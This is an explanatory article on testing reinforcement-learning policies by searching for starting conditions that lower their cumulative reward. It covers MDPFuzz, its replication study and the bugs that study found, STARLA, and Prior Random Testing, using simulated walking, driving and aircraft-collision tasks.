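# Testing reinforcement-learning policies by searching for inputs that lower their cumulative reward

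## How a trained policy is tested

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program to make a series of decisions. The program acts in an environment, usually a simulator, and after each action it receives a number called the reward. Training adjusts the program so that it collects more reward over time. The result is a policy, a rule that maps what the program observes to an action. Engineers have trained policies to drive cars, control robots and keep aircraft from colliding. A rare mistake in these tasks can be fatal, so a policy needs testing after training.

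One way to test a policy is to search for starting conditions from which it does badly. The search changes the starting conditions slightly, runs the policy again, and keeps the change if the policy earns less reward than before. *MDPFuzz* (Pang, Yuan and Wang, 2021) introduced a testing tool based on this idea, and later studies have confirmed some of its findings and disputed others.

### States, actions and rewards

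BipedalWalker is a simulated task in which a two-legged robot has to walk from the left end of a strip of terrain to the right. It is part of Gymnasium, a library of such tasks that researchers use to train and compare policies.

The simulator runs in steps. At each step, the environment has a state, which includes the robot's position, its joint angles and the shape of the ground. The policy receives an observation of that state. According to the Farama Foundation's *Bipedal Walker* page, the observation consists of 24 numbers: the angle and speed of the robot's body, the position and speed of each joint, whether each leg touches the ground, and ten distance readings of the terrain. It doesn't include coordinates, so the policy can't directly observe how far the robot has travelled. The policy then outputs an action, here four numbers between −1 and 1 that set the motors at the hips and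 knees, and the simulator computes the next state and the reward.

A Markov decision process is the mathematical description of this loop. It consists of a set of possible states, a set of possible actions, a transition function that gives the next state (or the probabilities of the possible next states), and a reward function. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action. For example, if the state includes the position and velocity of each of the robot's limbs, how the limbs got there makes no difference to what happens next. *Gimitest* (Gross, Mazouni and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the state from the observation, because the state may include information that the policy never receives, such as some physical properties of the system.

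An episode is one run of the policy, from a starting state to an end or a step limit. In BipedalWalker it ends early if the robot's body touches the ground, or if the robot passes the right end of the terrain. The return of an episode, also called its cumulative reward, is the sum of all the rewards collected in it:

$$G = r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t$$

Here *r*ₜ is the reward at step *t*, and *T* is the number of steps. The Farama Foundation's *Basic Usage* guide computes the return with a loop that takes an action, adds the reward to a running total, and repeats until the episode ends. For the walking robot, moving forward adds a little over 300 points by the end of the course, a fall subtracts 100, and each use of the motors subtracts a small amount. A good walk therefore ends with a return of about 300, and an immediate fall with about −100.

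Training algorithms commonly maximise a slightly different sum. Mazouni and Gotlieb (2024), in *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, write it as the expected value of Σ γᵗ⁻¹*r*ₜ, where the discount factor γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.99, a 100-point penalty for a fall at step 300 takes only about 5 points off the discounted sum. In the plain sum, the same penalty takes off the full 100 points whenever the fall happens.

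### What one test consists of

Mazouni and Gotlieb define a test as setting the environment to a chosen starting state, letting the policy act until the episode ends, and passing the final state to an oracle, a check that determines whether the episode was a failure. The test input is the starting state or, more generally, the environment's initial configuration. A failure is an episode that meets a bad condition stated in advance, such as a fall or a collision. Many papers call failures crashes or faults.

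The two-legged robot always begins in the same stance, so only the ground varies from test to test. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Kang, You and colleagues, 2026) describes the test input as a list of 15 numbers. In Pang and colleagues' version, these numbers set the order in which the robot meets flat ground, stairs, stumps and so on. Pang and colleagues keep the first stretch flat so that the robot does not fall at once, and put flat ground between any two hurdles so that a capable walker can get past both.

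They also stop each run after 300 steps, while Gymnasium allows 2,000 for the version of the course with stumps and pitfalls. Most of these tests therefore probably end well before the robot could reach the far end, and even a faultless run may earn only part of the 300 points.

The tester changes nothing after the first action. Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026), in *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, adopt this restriction to keep the scenario authentic, and Pang and colleagues argue for it at more length. If a tester moves the surrounding cars halfway through a drive, the scenes before and after the change no longer fit together, and a collision that follows may be one that could not happen on a road. Pang and colleagues acknowledge that a search that varies only the start may overlook failures. Adversarial tests drop the restriction and falsify what the policy observes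 during the episode.

Whether a test is repeatable also matters. If the simulator contains chance events, the same test input can lead to a fall on one run and not on the next, so a single run does not show whether that input causes failure. Mazouni and Gotlieb therefore fixed the random seed of BipedalWalker, so that each test input always gives the same episode. They knew of no way to make the driving simulator CARLA fully repeatable, because other vehicles choose their direction at random when they enter an intersection.

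### The return and the verdict

Each test produces a numerical return and a yes-or-no verdict from the oracle. For BipedalWalker, Pang and colleagues' oracle checks whether the robot's head touches the ground. The tester has to write a new condition like this for each environment.

A stricter oracle could count any plainly wrong action as an error. Much of the earlier testing of neural networks worked roughly like that, by looking for inconsistent predictions. To see how wrong actions affect driving, Pang and colleagues ran a policy 1,000 times in CARLA for 100 frames each, forcing the steering all the way to the left or right in some randomly chosen frames. With 1 percent of frames forced, no run ended in a collision. With 10 percent forced, 2.3 percent of runs did, and with 50 percent forced, 11.5 percent did. The policy usually recovered, so they count only concrete bad outcomes.

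An episode's return does not always match the test's verdict. In the simulated spacecraft landing described on the Farama Foundation's *Lunar Lander* page, an episode counts as a solution if it scores at least 200 points, and the lander loses points for tilting, burning fuel and being far from the pad. Mazouni and Gotlieb's oracle for the same task checks only whether the craft crashes or leaves the visible area, so a clumsy landing far from the pad may score below 200 and still pass. Some methods base the verdict on the return itself. AgentFuzz, as summarised by Kang and colleagues, labels an episode as failed whenever its total reward is below a preset threshold. This removes the need for a separate oracle, but any danger left out of the reward function is then left out of the verdict too.

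Developers often judge a policy by its average return, and an average can hide rare failures almost completely. Take 1,000 episodes of the walking robot, 990 of them good walks with a return of 300 and 10 of them falls with a return of −100:

$$\frac{990 \times 300 + 10 \times (-100)}{1000} = \frac{296{,}000}{1000} = 296$$

A second policy that never falls, but wastes some motor power and earns 296 every time, has the same average. Falls near the end of the course are even harder to detect from the average. By then the robot has collected most of its points, so its return might be 200 despite the penalty, and ten such falls lower the average only to 299. One failure per hundred episodes is realistic, since the BipedalWalker policy that Kang and colleagues tested failed in 1.6 percent of random runs.

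### Fuzzing, and what takes the place of code coverage

The search for such failures follows the procedure of fuzzing, a technique for finding bugs in ordinary software. A fuzzer automatically generates inputs, runs the program on them and records crashes and other unexpected behaviour. Most commonly, it starts from a few stored files, changes some bytes in one of them and runs the program on the result. It also records code coverage, meaning which parts of the program's code were executed. If the changed file reached code that no earlier file had, the fuzzer stores it to change further later; otherwise, it discards it. The process repeats for hours, and the small changes accumulate into inputs that purely random generation would hardly ever produce.

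Code coverage is of little use for testing a neural network. Almost every observation goes through the same multiplications and additions with different numbers, so a single uneventful episode executes practically all the code. Researchers who test image classifiers have instead used neuron coverage, which measures which units inside the network an input activates. Pang and colleagues decided against it because it rates one input at a time, while an episode is a chain of related states of any length, and because measuring it requires access to the inside of the network. Their method treats the policy as a black box. The tester can observe the states, the actions and the return, but not how the policy chooses an action.

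MDPFuzz uses two signals in place of code coverage. It keeps a changed test input if the return is lower than that of the input it came from, or if the episode passed through a sequence of states unlike those in earlier episodes. Pang and colleagues fairly compare the second signal to code coverage, since both measure novelty. The first signal does not depend on novelty, because a test input can lower the return by leading to the same behaviour as before, only somewhat worse.

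### The environments

Researchers have tried this kind of search on a small set of simulated tasks, most of them standard exercises.

In Cart Pole, the policy pushes a cart left or right along a track to keep a pole hinged to its top upright. The Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole* page gives the reward as 1 point per step, so, as Lin and colleagues point out, all episodes that last to the step limit earn the same return. In MountainCar, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth in a valley to build enough momentum to climb the right-hand hill. Each step subtracts 1 point, according to the Farama Foundation's *Mountain Car* page, and the episode stops after 200 steps. In Lunar Lander, the spacecraft task mentioned above, the craft starts at the top of the screen with a push in some direction, and the policy fires its engines to bring it down safely. A safe landing adds a final 100 points,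 and a crash subtracts 100.

CARLA is a detailed driving simulator with city streets and other traffic. The car earns reward for following its route and loses it for collisions, speeding and running red lights. ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. The original looks up its advice in a large table. The version under test replaces the table with 45 small neural networks that recommend a weak or strong turn to either side, or no turn. In Cooperative Navigation, several agents have to spread out over an equal number of landmarks without colliding.

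Some of these policies do not come from reinforcement learning. The ACAS Xu networks learned from labelled examples, and one of the two CARLA policies in Pang and colleagues' study learned by imitating an expert driver. The search still works on them because it needs a reward from the environment and does not depend on how the policy was trained.

The test inputs and failure conditions below follow Pang and colleagues for the first four environments, Mazouni and Gotlieb for Lunar Lander and Cart Pole, and Kang and colleagues for MountainCar.

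| Environment | What the test input sets | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| BipedalWalker | The order of ground types along the course | The robot falls |
| CARLA | The positions and angles of all 100 vehicles | The car hits a vehicle or a building |
| ACAS Xu | The positions and speeds of the aircraft | Two aircraft collide |
| Cooperative Navigation | The positions of three agents | Two agents collide |
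| Lunar Lander | The initial push, as two numbers, over a fixed landscape | The craft crashes or leaves the visible area |
| Cart Pole | The position and velocity of cart and pole | The pole tilts too far or the cart leaves its range |
| MountainCar | The car's starting position | The car does not reach the goal within 200 steps |

Studies that use the same environment sometimes use different oracles. In CARLA, Kang and colleagues also count an episode as a failure if the car does not reach its destination within 200 steps. A car that brakes at the start and never moves again would fail their test but pass Pang and colleagues' test, provided nothing runs into it. The two studies' CARLA failure counts are therefore not directly comparable.

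## The rule step by step

MDPFuzz works from a pool, a stored list of test inputs that the search can change and run again. Pang and colleagues set out the procedure in pseudocode. Without its novelty test, it goes as follows:

1. Draw test inputs at random, run an episode from each, and put them all in the pool together with their returns.
2. Pick one input from the pool. This is the parent.
3. Copy the parent and change the copy slightly at random. The changed copy is the mutant. Check that it is a valid starting state.
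4. Run an episode from the mutant.
5. If the oracle reports a failure, add the mutant to a separate list of failures.
6. If there was no failure, compare the two returns. Put the mutant in the pool if its return is lower than its parent's, and discard it otherwise.
7. Go back to step 2 until the time is up.

Step 6 is the reward-lowering rule. The complete MDPFuzz also keeps any surviving mutant that passes the novelty test. The reward-only version, which Mazouni and Gotlieb call "Fuzzer", leaves that option out.

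Pang and colleagues spent two hours on step 1 and twelve hours on the rest. In CARLA, their mutations added random numbers, mostly between −2 and 2, to the vehicles' starting positions. In BipedalWalker, they added a small random whole number to the code for a ground type. Ground types are categories, such as flat ground and stairs, so even the smallest change swaps one kind of terrain for another.

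The validity check in step 3 depends on the environment. CARLA itself rejects abnormal starting states, and all the mutants passed. For ACAS Xu, Pang and colleagues kept every aircraft below 1,100 feet per second, within the system's normal range. They also required that a good enough policy could avoid failure from each input.

### What the tester has to supply and observe

The reward-lowering rule uses only the return and the oracle's verdict from each episode. Only the oracle and the novelty test use the sequence of states.

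MDPFuzz is a black-box method, so the tester doesn't need to see the network, its training data, or the equations inside the simulator. With access to the network and a differentiable simulator, a tester could calculate which small change to the input would lower the return fastest. MDPFuzz can't do that, so it tries random changes and then checks whether they helped.

Mazouni and Gotlieb published their re-implementation as a Python package. According to PyPI's *Replicate of MDPFuzz* page, a user must write one component that generates inputs, mutates them, loads the policy and runs a test. The user can then run the search with or without the novelty test, or run random testing, which draws every input independently.

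Someone testing a finished product may not have the reward function used in training. They would have to write one before starting the search, and their choice would influence which mutants the search keeps.

### The sensitivity score

The search does not give every input in the pool the same chance of being the next parent. Whenever an input enters the pool, the search makes another slightly changed copy of it, runs an episode from that copy, and calculates a sensitivity score:

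$$E = \frac{|r - r_\Delta|}{\lVert \Delta S \rVert_2}$$

Here *r* is the return from the input itself and *r*_Δ is the return from the changed copy. The denominator is the size of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each number in the input. The probability of picking input *k* is its share of all the scores in the pool:

$$P(k) = \frac{E_k}{\sum_i E_i}$$

Suppose a test input consists of two numbers, and the search changes them by 0.3 and 0.4, so the size of the change is 0.5. If the return drops from 300 to 290, the score is 10 / 0.5 = 20. If a change of the same size lowers another input's return from 150 to 149, the score is 1 / 0.5 = 2. The search will pick the input with a return of 300 ten times as often as the one with a return of 150.

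A mutant's return determines whether it enters the pool, and its sensitivity determines how often the search uses it afterwards. The search therefore does not start with the inputs on which the policy does worst. The formula takes the absolute difference, so a rise in return from 300 to 310 would also give a score of 20.

Pang and colleagues borrowed the idea from adversarial attacks, in which small changes to an observation can disrupt a policy. They expect that if a small change to the starting state has a large effect, further changes will reveal new behaviour. That is a plausible guess, but the search spends little time on inputs with a low and stable return, even if they are close to a failure.

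Scoring also requires at least one extra episode for each input that enters the pool, so if the search keeps half of its mutants, about a third of all episodes go into scoring. As Pang and colleagues describe the calculation, it uses only the return of the extra episode, so the search does not record a failure if the changed copy fails.

One random change is also a small sample. The pseudocode never repeats the measurement, so in a simulator with random events the score partly reflects luck. If two runs of the same CARLA input differ by 15 points, a change of size 0.5 gives a score of 30 (15 / 0.5) even when the change had no effect.

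Mazouni and Gotlieb define sensitivity as the difference in return, without dividing by the size of the change to the input. Omitting the division makes little difference for inputs with many numbers. Their CARLA input has 406, and if each received independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, nearly every change would have a size close to 20. Lunar Lander's input has only two numbers, so one random change can easily be several times larger than another, and an input can get a high score just because its change was large.

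If every score in the pool is zero, the formula for *P*(*k*) divides zero by zero. Mazouni and Gotlieb found this problem in the original code for Cooperative Navigation. Because of a bug, the code calculated a changed copy of the input but then ran the unchanged input again, which should have made every sensitivity zero. Another bug had hidden this. When they corrected that other bug, the sensitivities all became zero, and the program crashed because it didn't handle this case.

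### A lineage in numbers

The table below follows a reward-only search that starts from two random inputs, A with a return of 300 and B with a return of 150. The numbers are invented.

| Parent | Parent's return | Mutant | Mutant's return | What the search does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300 | A1 | 280 | Keeps A1 |
| A1 | 280 | A2 | 290 | Discards A2 |
| A | 300 | A3 | 290 | Keeps A3 |
| B | 150 | B1 | 160 | Discards B1 |
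| A1 | 280 | A4 | −40, with a fall | Lists A4 as a failure, outside the pool |

A2 has a lower return than A, the input from which its lineage began, but the search discards it because the rule compares it only with its parent, A1. A3 has the same return as A2, and could even be the same test input, but the search keeps it because its parent is A, which has a higher return. B1 has a far lower return than every surviving member of A's lineage, but the search discards it because its parent, B, has a slightly lower one.

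The return therefore falls at every step along any single line of descent, but the rule does not compare returns across lineages. The average return of the pool can rise even when the search follows the rule. The average of A and B is 225 at the start. Adding A1 raises it to 243, and adding A3 raises it to 255.

Comparing each mutant with its parent lets the search keep exploring near A. If it kept only mutants that scored below everything in the pool, it would discard all of A's descendants until one scored below 150, and it would spend nearly all its effort on B. It might then never find failures near A. The disadvantage of comparing with the parent is that the pool fills up with inputs on which the policy does quite well.

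The rule does not set a minimum drop in return either. A mutant with a return of 299.9 would enter the pool as A's descendant, and in BipedalWalker a little extra motor power would cause a drop that small.

Chance also distorts these comparisons. Suppose an input would average 280 over many runs but gets 262 on the only run the search makes. The search stores 262 and never measures the input again, so it will probably discard a mutant that averages 270, even though that average is lower than the original input's. Unlucky runs are also more likely to get an input into the pool, so the stored returns will tend to be lower than the inputs' true averages.

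### How the pool grows

The search adds a mutant that fails to the list of failures and does not use it as a parent, so new mutants come only from inputs that the policy survived. This reduces how often the search finds copies of failures it already has, but does not prevent it. For example, A1 stays in the pool after its mutant A4 fails, so the search may pick A1 again and find almost the same fall. No step checks whether a new failure differs from earlier ones.

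Random inputs from step 1 are an exception, because the pseudocode adds them to the pool without checking them for failure. Pang and colleagues say that hardly any of theirs failed, so this probably mattered little in their experiments. It could matter elsewhere, such as in the BipedalWalker searches that Kang and colleagues started with 1,000 inputs. At their policy's failure rate of 1.6 percent, the pseudocode would put about 16 failures in the pool from the start, and small changes to them may well produce more failures.

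The pseudocode never removes an input from the pool. As the pool grows, each input has a smaller chance of being picked, and long lines of descent become unlikely. A simple calculation gives an idea of their length. Assume that all sensitivities are equal, and count how many mutations separate each input in the pool from the random input at the start of its lineage. When the pool grows from *n*₀ random inputs to *n* inputs in total, the average count is

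$$\frac{1}{n_0+1} + \frac{1}{n_0+2} + \dots + \frac{1}{n} \approx \ln\frac{n}{n_0}$$

In their replication, Mazouni and Gotlieb allowed 5,000 tests, including 1,000 for the sampling phase, which leaves at most 4,000 mutants. If half of the mutants enter the pool, it ends with 3,000 inputs, and the average is ln 3, or about 1.1 mutations. Kang and colleagues ran MDPFuzz on BipedalWalker for twelve hours, enough for about 359,000 tests. Under the same assumptions, the average is only about 5.

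Real sensitivities are unequal, so some lineages will be much longer than this. Still, with a small budget, such a search mostly explores inputs close to the random ones. It can't keep lowering the return for long, and its results probably depend heavily on which random inputs it draws.

Pang and colleagues write that in ACAS Xu the reward-only search found hardly any new failures after four hours and soon stopped because it "runs out of seeds", meaning inputs to mutate. This doesn't fit their pseudocode, which never removes an input from the pool. Perhaps the program they ran removed inputs that had stopped producing lower returns. The published code doesn't show whether it did, because Mazouni and Gotlieb found a reward-only version in it only for BipedalWalker.

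### Other searches that use the return

Hill climbing is the simplest way to search for a low return. It keeps a single test input, tries a small change, and moves to the changed input if the return is lower. (The name comes from searches for a maximum; here the search goes down.) If it has moved from A, with a return of 300, to A1, with 280, it rejects A2, with 290, just as MDPFuzz does. But hill climbing has discarded A, so it is stuck if every small change to A1 raises the return, whereas MDPFuzz can pick A, B or any other input in its pool.

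*Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models* (2023) describes an earlier use of local search on mazes. The researchers trained policies to navigate automatically generated 3D mazes, then changed the mazes step by step based on how well the policy performed. The search produced mazes that the training generator could not have made. A policy may score low in such a maze because it never had a chance to learn that kind of task, which is one reason to limit mutations to valid starting states.

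Local searches can also get stuck among known failures. *DreamTest* (2026) compares hill climbing, a genetic algorithm and simple ranking, all guided by a learned model that predicts test outcomes. In the DonkeyCar driving task, the genetic algorithm found a wider range of failures when the predictions were less accurate. The proposed explanation is that accurate predictions kept the search in one dense area of known failures, while errors helped it leave. These searches used predicted scores, so the result doesn't transfer directly to a search on measured returns. But it does suggest that following a good signal closely can reduce the variety of failures a search finds.

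*AgentFuzz*, a four-page workshop paper by Li, Wan and Özbek (2022), proposed a method that defines failure by a fixed threshold on the return. With a threshold of 100, A4 would be the only failure in the lineage table. The parent's return would not affect any of the verdicts. MDPFuzz has a separate oracle, so a badly designed reward slows its search but doesn't change what counts as a failure. Kang and colleagues left AgentFuzz out of their comparison because it lacked public code or was too difficult to replicate.

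#### STARLA

*A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2022) separates two kinds of fault. A functional fault is an episode that reaches an unsafe state, and a reward fault is an episode whose return is at or below a threshold. In the paper's example, a car earns a point for each step above 60 miles per hour and loses one for each step below. An episode in which the car drives at 25 is a reward fault even if it endangers no one, while an episode in which the car speeds into a collision can have a high return.

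Their method, STARLA, looks for functional faults with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and changes the best candidates in a population. Each candidate *e* is a whole episode, written as a list of states and actions. STARLA tries to minimise three quantities:

$$f_1(e) = \sum_t r_t \qquad f_2(e) = 1 - \Pr(\text{fault in } e) \qquad f_3(e) = \frac{1}{|e|}\sum_i \left(p_i - q_i\right)$$

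The quantity *f*₁ is the return. For *f*₂, a separate machine-learning model estimates the probability of a fault from the kinds of states that occur in the episode. In *f*₃, *p*ᵢ is the probability that the policy assigned to the action it chose at step *i*, *q*ᵢ is the probability of its second choice, and |*e*| is the number of steps. A low *f*₃ means the policy was often close to choosing a different action.

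Zolfagharian and colleagues added the fault probability because a dangerous episode can earn a high return, as in the speeding car example. The certainty measure is for cases where neither the return nor the predicted fault probability looks alarming, but a small change could make the policy choose another action.

STARLA compares candidates across the whole population. An episode that is best on any one of the three measures gets the top rank, even if it is poor on the other two. An episode with a return of 290 would get no credit for scoring lower than its parent's 300 if others in the population scored 150. STARLA also needs more information than MDPFuzz, including episodes from the policy's training and the policy's estimates of the future reward from each action.

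Its candidates are also less realistic. STARLA creates many of them by joining the beginning of one episode to the end of another at a point where the policy values the available actions similarly in both. It runs these combinations only after the search is over. If the policy then chooses an unexpected action, STARLA replaces the observed state with the one from the planned episode and checks whether the policy acts as planned. Zolfagharian and colleagues argue that the two states are usually very similar and that real sensors are noisy anyway. Still, some of STARLA's failures depend on a substituted observation and might not happen if the policy ran from the same starting state without the substitution.

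Zolfagharian and colleagues tested STARLA on Cart Pole, where the only fault was leaving the track, and on a version of MountainCar in which driving over the left-hand hill counts as a fault. In Cart Pole, with 6,941 episodes each, STARLA found an average of 2,861 faulty episodes and random testing found 2,291, a gain of 25 percent. In MountainCar, with 4,448 episodes each, STARLA found an average of 657 and random testing found 591, a gain of 11 percent. When they left STARLA's 1,500 initial random episodes out of its episode count, the gains were 32 and 19.5 percent.

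Faults were easy to find in these policies. The Cart Pole policy kept the pole up for an average of only 124 of 200 steps, and about a third of the random episodes were faulty, so the results are little evidence of how well the search finds rare failures. The totals also combine the effects of all three measures. The return may not have helped much in Cart Pole, where a low return just means a short episode. Many short episodes end because the pole tips over, which was not a fault in this study.

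### The original results

Pang and colleagues tested five models with the complete MDPFuzz, including its novelty test. They ran each search three times for twelve hours. The table gives the mean ± standard deviation over the three runs. The last column is the hit ratio, the number of failures divided by the number of mutants.

| Tested model | Step limit | Mutants | Failures | Hit ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
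| CARLA, reinforcement learning | 100 | 3,476.7 ± 165.3 | 161.7 ± 10.4 | 4.65% |
| CARLA, imitation learning | 200 | 3,166.7 ± 25.0 | 88.0 ± 7.0 | 2.78% |
| BipedalWalker | 300 | 6,602.0 ± 149.5 | 124.0 ± 10.0 | 1.88% |
| ACAS Xu | 100 | 161,542.7 ± 1,226.2 | 135.7 ± 12.7 | 0.084% |
| Cooperative Navigation | 100 | 531,200.3 ± 1,983.5 | 80.7 ± 4.9 | 0.015% |

In one of the CARLA failures, the car starts from a standstill, not in contact with anything. The policy accelerates the car for five seconds without adjusting the steering, and the car hits a fence.

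The number of mutants depends mostly on the simulator's speed. CARLA averaged about one mutant every 12 seconds, and Cooperative Navigation about 12 every second. A twelve-hour limit therefore allows very different amounts of searching in different environments and on different computers. The failure counts were fairly stable between runs, but there were only three runs.

MDPFuzz found failures in all five models, two of which were leading entries in CARLA driving competitions. It is unclear from the counts how much the search contributed, because Pang and colleagues did not run random testing for the same twelve hours. They compared MDPFuzz only with a reward-only version of itself.

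In CARLA, MDPFuzz's sampling phase found one collision in two hours of random sampling with the reinforcement-learning policy. At that rate, twelve hours of random sampling would find about six, or perhaps twelve if none of the time was spent computing sensitivity scores. MDPFuzz found about 162. An estimate from a single collision could easily be several times too low or too high, but the gap is large enough that the search probably helped.

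The case for BipedalWalker is much weaker. MDPFuzz's hit ratio of 1.88 percent is close to the random failure rate of Kang and colleagues' policy. Both teams used a publicly available policy trained with the same algorithm, but their setups must have differed somewhat, since Pang and colleagues report almost no failures among their random inputs. The original study did not include a random-testing run, so its BipedalWalker result does not show whether the search was better than chance.

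Bugs also make the figures in the last row, 531,200 mutants and 81 failures, unreliable. Mazouni and Gotlieb found that in the original code for Cooperative Navigation, the pool held references to the starting states instead of copies. The simulator went on changing those states, so by the end of an episode the stored "starting" state had become the final one. An episode that begins from a mutated final state is likely to be very short. After they fixed this bug and the sensitivity bug, the search completed fewer than half as many tests in the same time. The uncorrected code gave results like the published ones, so they concluded that the bugs were already there when Pang and colleagues ran their evaluation.

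In BipedalWalker, the code that ensured a mutant differed from its parent had been disabled. Mazouni and Gotlieb estimated that about 20 percent of mutations changed nothing. If the bug was present in the original runs, roughly 1,300 of the 6,602 tests repeated an input already in the pool. Fixing the bug made no visible difference to the number of failures they found.

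## When a falling return leads to failures

The reward-lowering rule rests on Pang and colleagues' assumption that a low return suggests a high risk of catastrophic failure. If that is true, test inputs near a failure already produce slightly lower returns than others, and a search that keeps lowering the return will move towards the failure.

For a falling return to lead the search to failures, failures must earn low returns, and the return must also fall gradually as inputs get closer to them. Pang and colleagues ask only for the first condition, writing that testers can choose other failure conditions provided the bad states bring "reasonably low rewards". But once a mutant has failed, the oracle has reported it, and the search no longer needs its return. The search uses returns to decide which surviving mutants to keep, so the mutants closer to failure need to have lower returns.

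Suppose a walking robot has to step over a stump and falls if the stump is more than 45 centimetres high. Each mutation changes the height by up to 5 centimetres. If every extra centimetre slows the robot and lowers its return by 2 points, a search that starts from a 20-centimetre stump can keep mutants of 24, 28 and 31 centimetres and eventually reach a fall. If the robot instead gets 300 points on every stump it can cross, the 24-centimetre mutant scores no lower than its parent, so the search discards it. The search then finds a fall only if one of its random starting stumps is higher than 40 centimetres, however large the penalty for falling.

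### Four kinds of reward

This kind of search works best when the policy is rewarded for steady progress. In MountainCar, each step subtracts 1 from the return and the policy fails if it needs more than 200 steps, so the return and whether the policy fails both depend on time. A car that reaches the goal with a return of −190 was ten steps from failing. Lin and colleagues mapped the returns from 10,000 random tests. The failures formed a region near the centre of the map, surrounded by inputs with low returns, so a search that lowers the return here will tend to reach the failures.

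Progress rewards can also lead a search towards episodes that are slow but safe. For example, with a limit of 300 steps, the robot in BipedalWalker might climb a course full of stairs carefully, never come close to falling, and cover enough ground to earn 40 points. On a flatter course, it might run, earn 70 points and barely clear the last pit. The flatter course is closer to a failure, but a search that starts from it will keep changes that slow the robot down. Falling into the pit would lower the return to about −30, but the returns of runs that clear the pit don't reflect how close the robot came to falling.

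Lin and colleagues found a similar problem in Lunar Lander. The failures were mostly in one corner of the map, where the horizontal and vertical parts of the initial push were both strong. But some safe landings after weak pushes, in the middle of the map, also earned low returns. MDPFuzz ran many of its tests in that middle region, probably because of these low returns.

When the reward is 1 point per step survived, the return doesn't guide the search toward failures. In Lin and colleagues' version of Cart Pole, every successful episode lasts 500 steps and earns 500 points. The policy fails if the pole reaches 12 degrees, but a pole that sways to 11 degrees and recovers scores the same as one that hardly moves. Every surviving mutant therefore ties with its surviving parent and is discarded, because the search keeps only mutants that lower the reward. If the search uses reward alone, its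 pool stays almost unchanged after the sampling phase.

The sensitivity score may still help on Cart Pole. For an input that the policy survives, the score is zero unless the changed copy fails. An input that failed during sampling will usually have a positive score, because its copy rarely fails at exactly the same step. The search therefore picks parents only from inputs close to failures. This may be why Mazouni and Gotlieb's reward-only search found more failures on Cart Pole than random testing did, even though the rule gave the search no guidance.

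A reward given only at the end of the episode causes the same difficulty if it can take only two values. Suppose a robot arm earns 1 point when it drops a block into a box and nothing otherwise. All successful episodes earn 1 point, whether the block lands in the centre or catches the rim. If the arm instead loses a point for every centimetre between the block and the centre of the box, successful episodes will have different returns. The search can then move from a 2-centimetre error to a 6-centimetre one and then to a miss.

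The last kind of reward omits the harm that the oracle checks for, as in Zolfagharian and colleagues' example of a car that is rewarded only for speed. Searching for lower returns would lead to slow driving and away from high-speed collisions, even if the return were perfectly smooth.

Even when the reward penalises a harm, a low return may not indicate that harm, because other parts of the reward can outweigh the penalty. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2026), in *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often low returns and collisions occur together in Simple Spread (also called Cooperative Navigation), where the reward penalises collisions. They ran 25,000 random episodes for each of two sets of policies and labelled the 5 percent with the lowest returns as failures. When the agents shared one network, 22.1 percent of the low-return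 episodes contained a collision, compared with 15.9 percent of the others. When each agent had its own network, the figures were 47.6 and 21.7 percent.

Low returns were therefore only a weak sign of collisions. These percentages imply that the low-return group contained only about 7 percent of all episodes with a collision when the agents shared a network, and about 10 percent when they did not. A random group of the same size would have contained 5 percent. A search for low returns in this task would find some collisions, but most happen in episodes with ordinary returns.

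If the return is flat or misleading, a tester can replace it with another score. For Cart Pole, the largest angle the pole reaches would distinguish a near-failure from an easy success. *DreamTest* describes a method that learns a score from records of the policy's training. A model simulates several possible episodes from a candidate input, and the score is the average predicted probability of failure. This requires step-by-step training records, which a black-box tester may not have. The records also come from earlier versions of the policy. *DreamTest* reports rerunning 4,547 recorded inputs from a parking task with the final policy. The policy passed 71 inputs recorded as failures and failed 20 recorded as passes, so the failure rate dropped from 2.6 to 1.4 percent.

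### Does reward guidance work on well-trained policies?

Lin and colleagues object to reward guidance more generally, arguing that a well-trained policy earns consistently high rewards under normal conditions, so its return hardly distinguishes one test input from another. If so, the search would work worst on policies that are nearly ready for use, whose rare failures are the hardest to find by other means.

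The experiments used policies that seldom failed. Training was repeated until 100,000 random tests of a policy produced at least one failure but fewer than 500. The four tasks were Cart Pole, Lunar Lander, MountainCar and Humanoid, in which a simulated two-legged robot has to walk for 1,000 steps without falling. Each Humanoid test slightly changes 47 numbers that set the robot's starting positions and speeds.

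The returns varied more than the objection suggests. Only Cart Pole had the same return for every success, and this was because of its reward function. Even a badly trained policy would earn 500 points whenever it succeeded. The MountainCar policy failed least often, in 56 of 100,000 random tests, but its returns were the clearest guide to failures. In Humanoid, some failures were near inputs with medium returns and others among inputs with high returns. So reward design seems to matter more than the amount of training, at least in these four tasks.

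Gross and colleagues' results partly support the objection. They used a genetic algorithm to look for starting positions with low returns, and tested policies from several stages of training. At each stage, they set the failure threshold so that 5 percent of random episodes fell below it. With a separate network for each agent, the search raised this share to 25.6 percent at an early stage, 6.8 percent at a middle stage and 16.3 percent at the last stage. With a shared network, it raised the share to about 30 percent at most of the earlier stages and 11.5 percent for the fully trained policy. The search therefore generally helped less with better policies, though the decline wasn't steady, and it still helped with the best ones. These figures count low returns, so they don't measure how many collisions the search found.

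### Prior Random Testing

Lin and colleagues propose Prior Random Testing (PRT), which does not use the reward. They assume that policies are more likely to fail at harder tasks, and that people can often tell from a task's description what would make it hard. For example, a pole that starts with a strong tilt and high speed is harder to balance than one that starts upright and still. But a policy can pass a hard test and fail an easier one, so PRT spreads its tests over the whole range of inputs while giving priority to the hard ones.

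Before testing, the tester names the hardest value for each number in the test input. For Cart Pole, Lunar Lander and Humanoid, Lin and colleagues chose the two ends of each range. For MountainCar, they chose the middle, where the car starts near the bottom of the valley with no speed. PRT then generates the inputs as follows:

1. Draw the first input at random.
2. For each number in the input, find the value farthest from all the values in earlier inputs.
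3. Choose the number with the largest such distance relative to its range, and set it close to that value.
4. Keep only the earlier inputs that are similar in this number, and repeat steps 2 and 3 for the remaining numbers.
5. When every number has a value, add the new input to the list and return to step 2.

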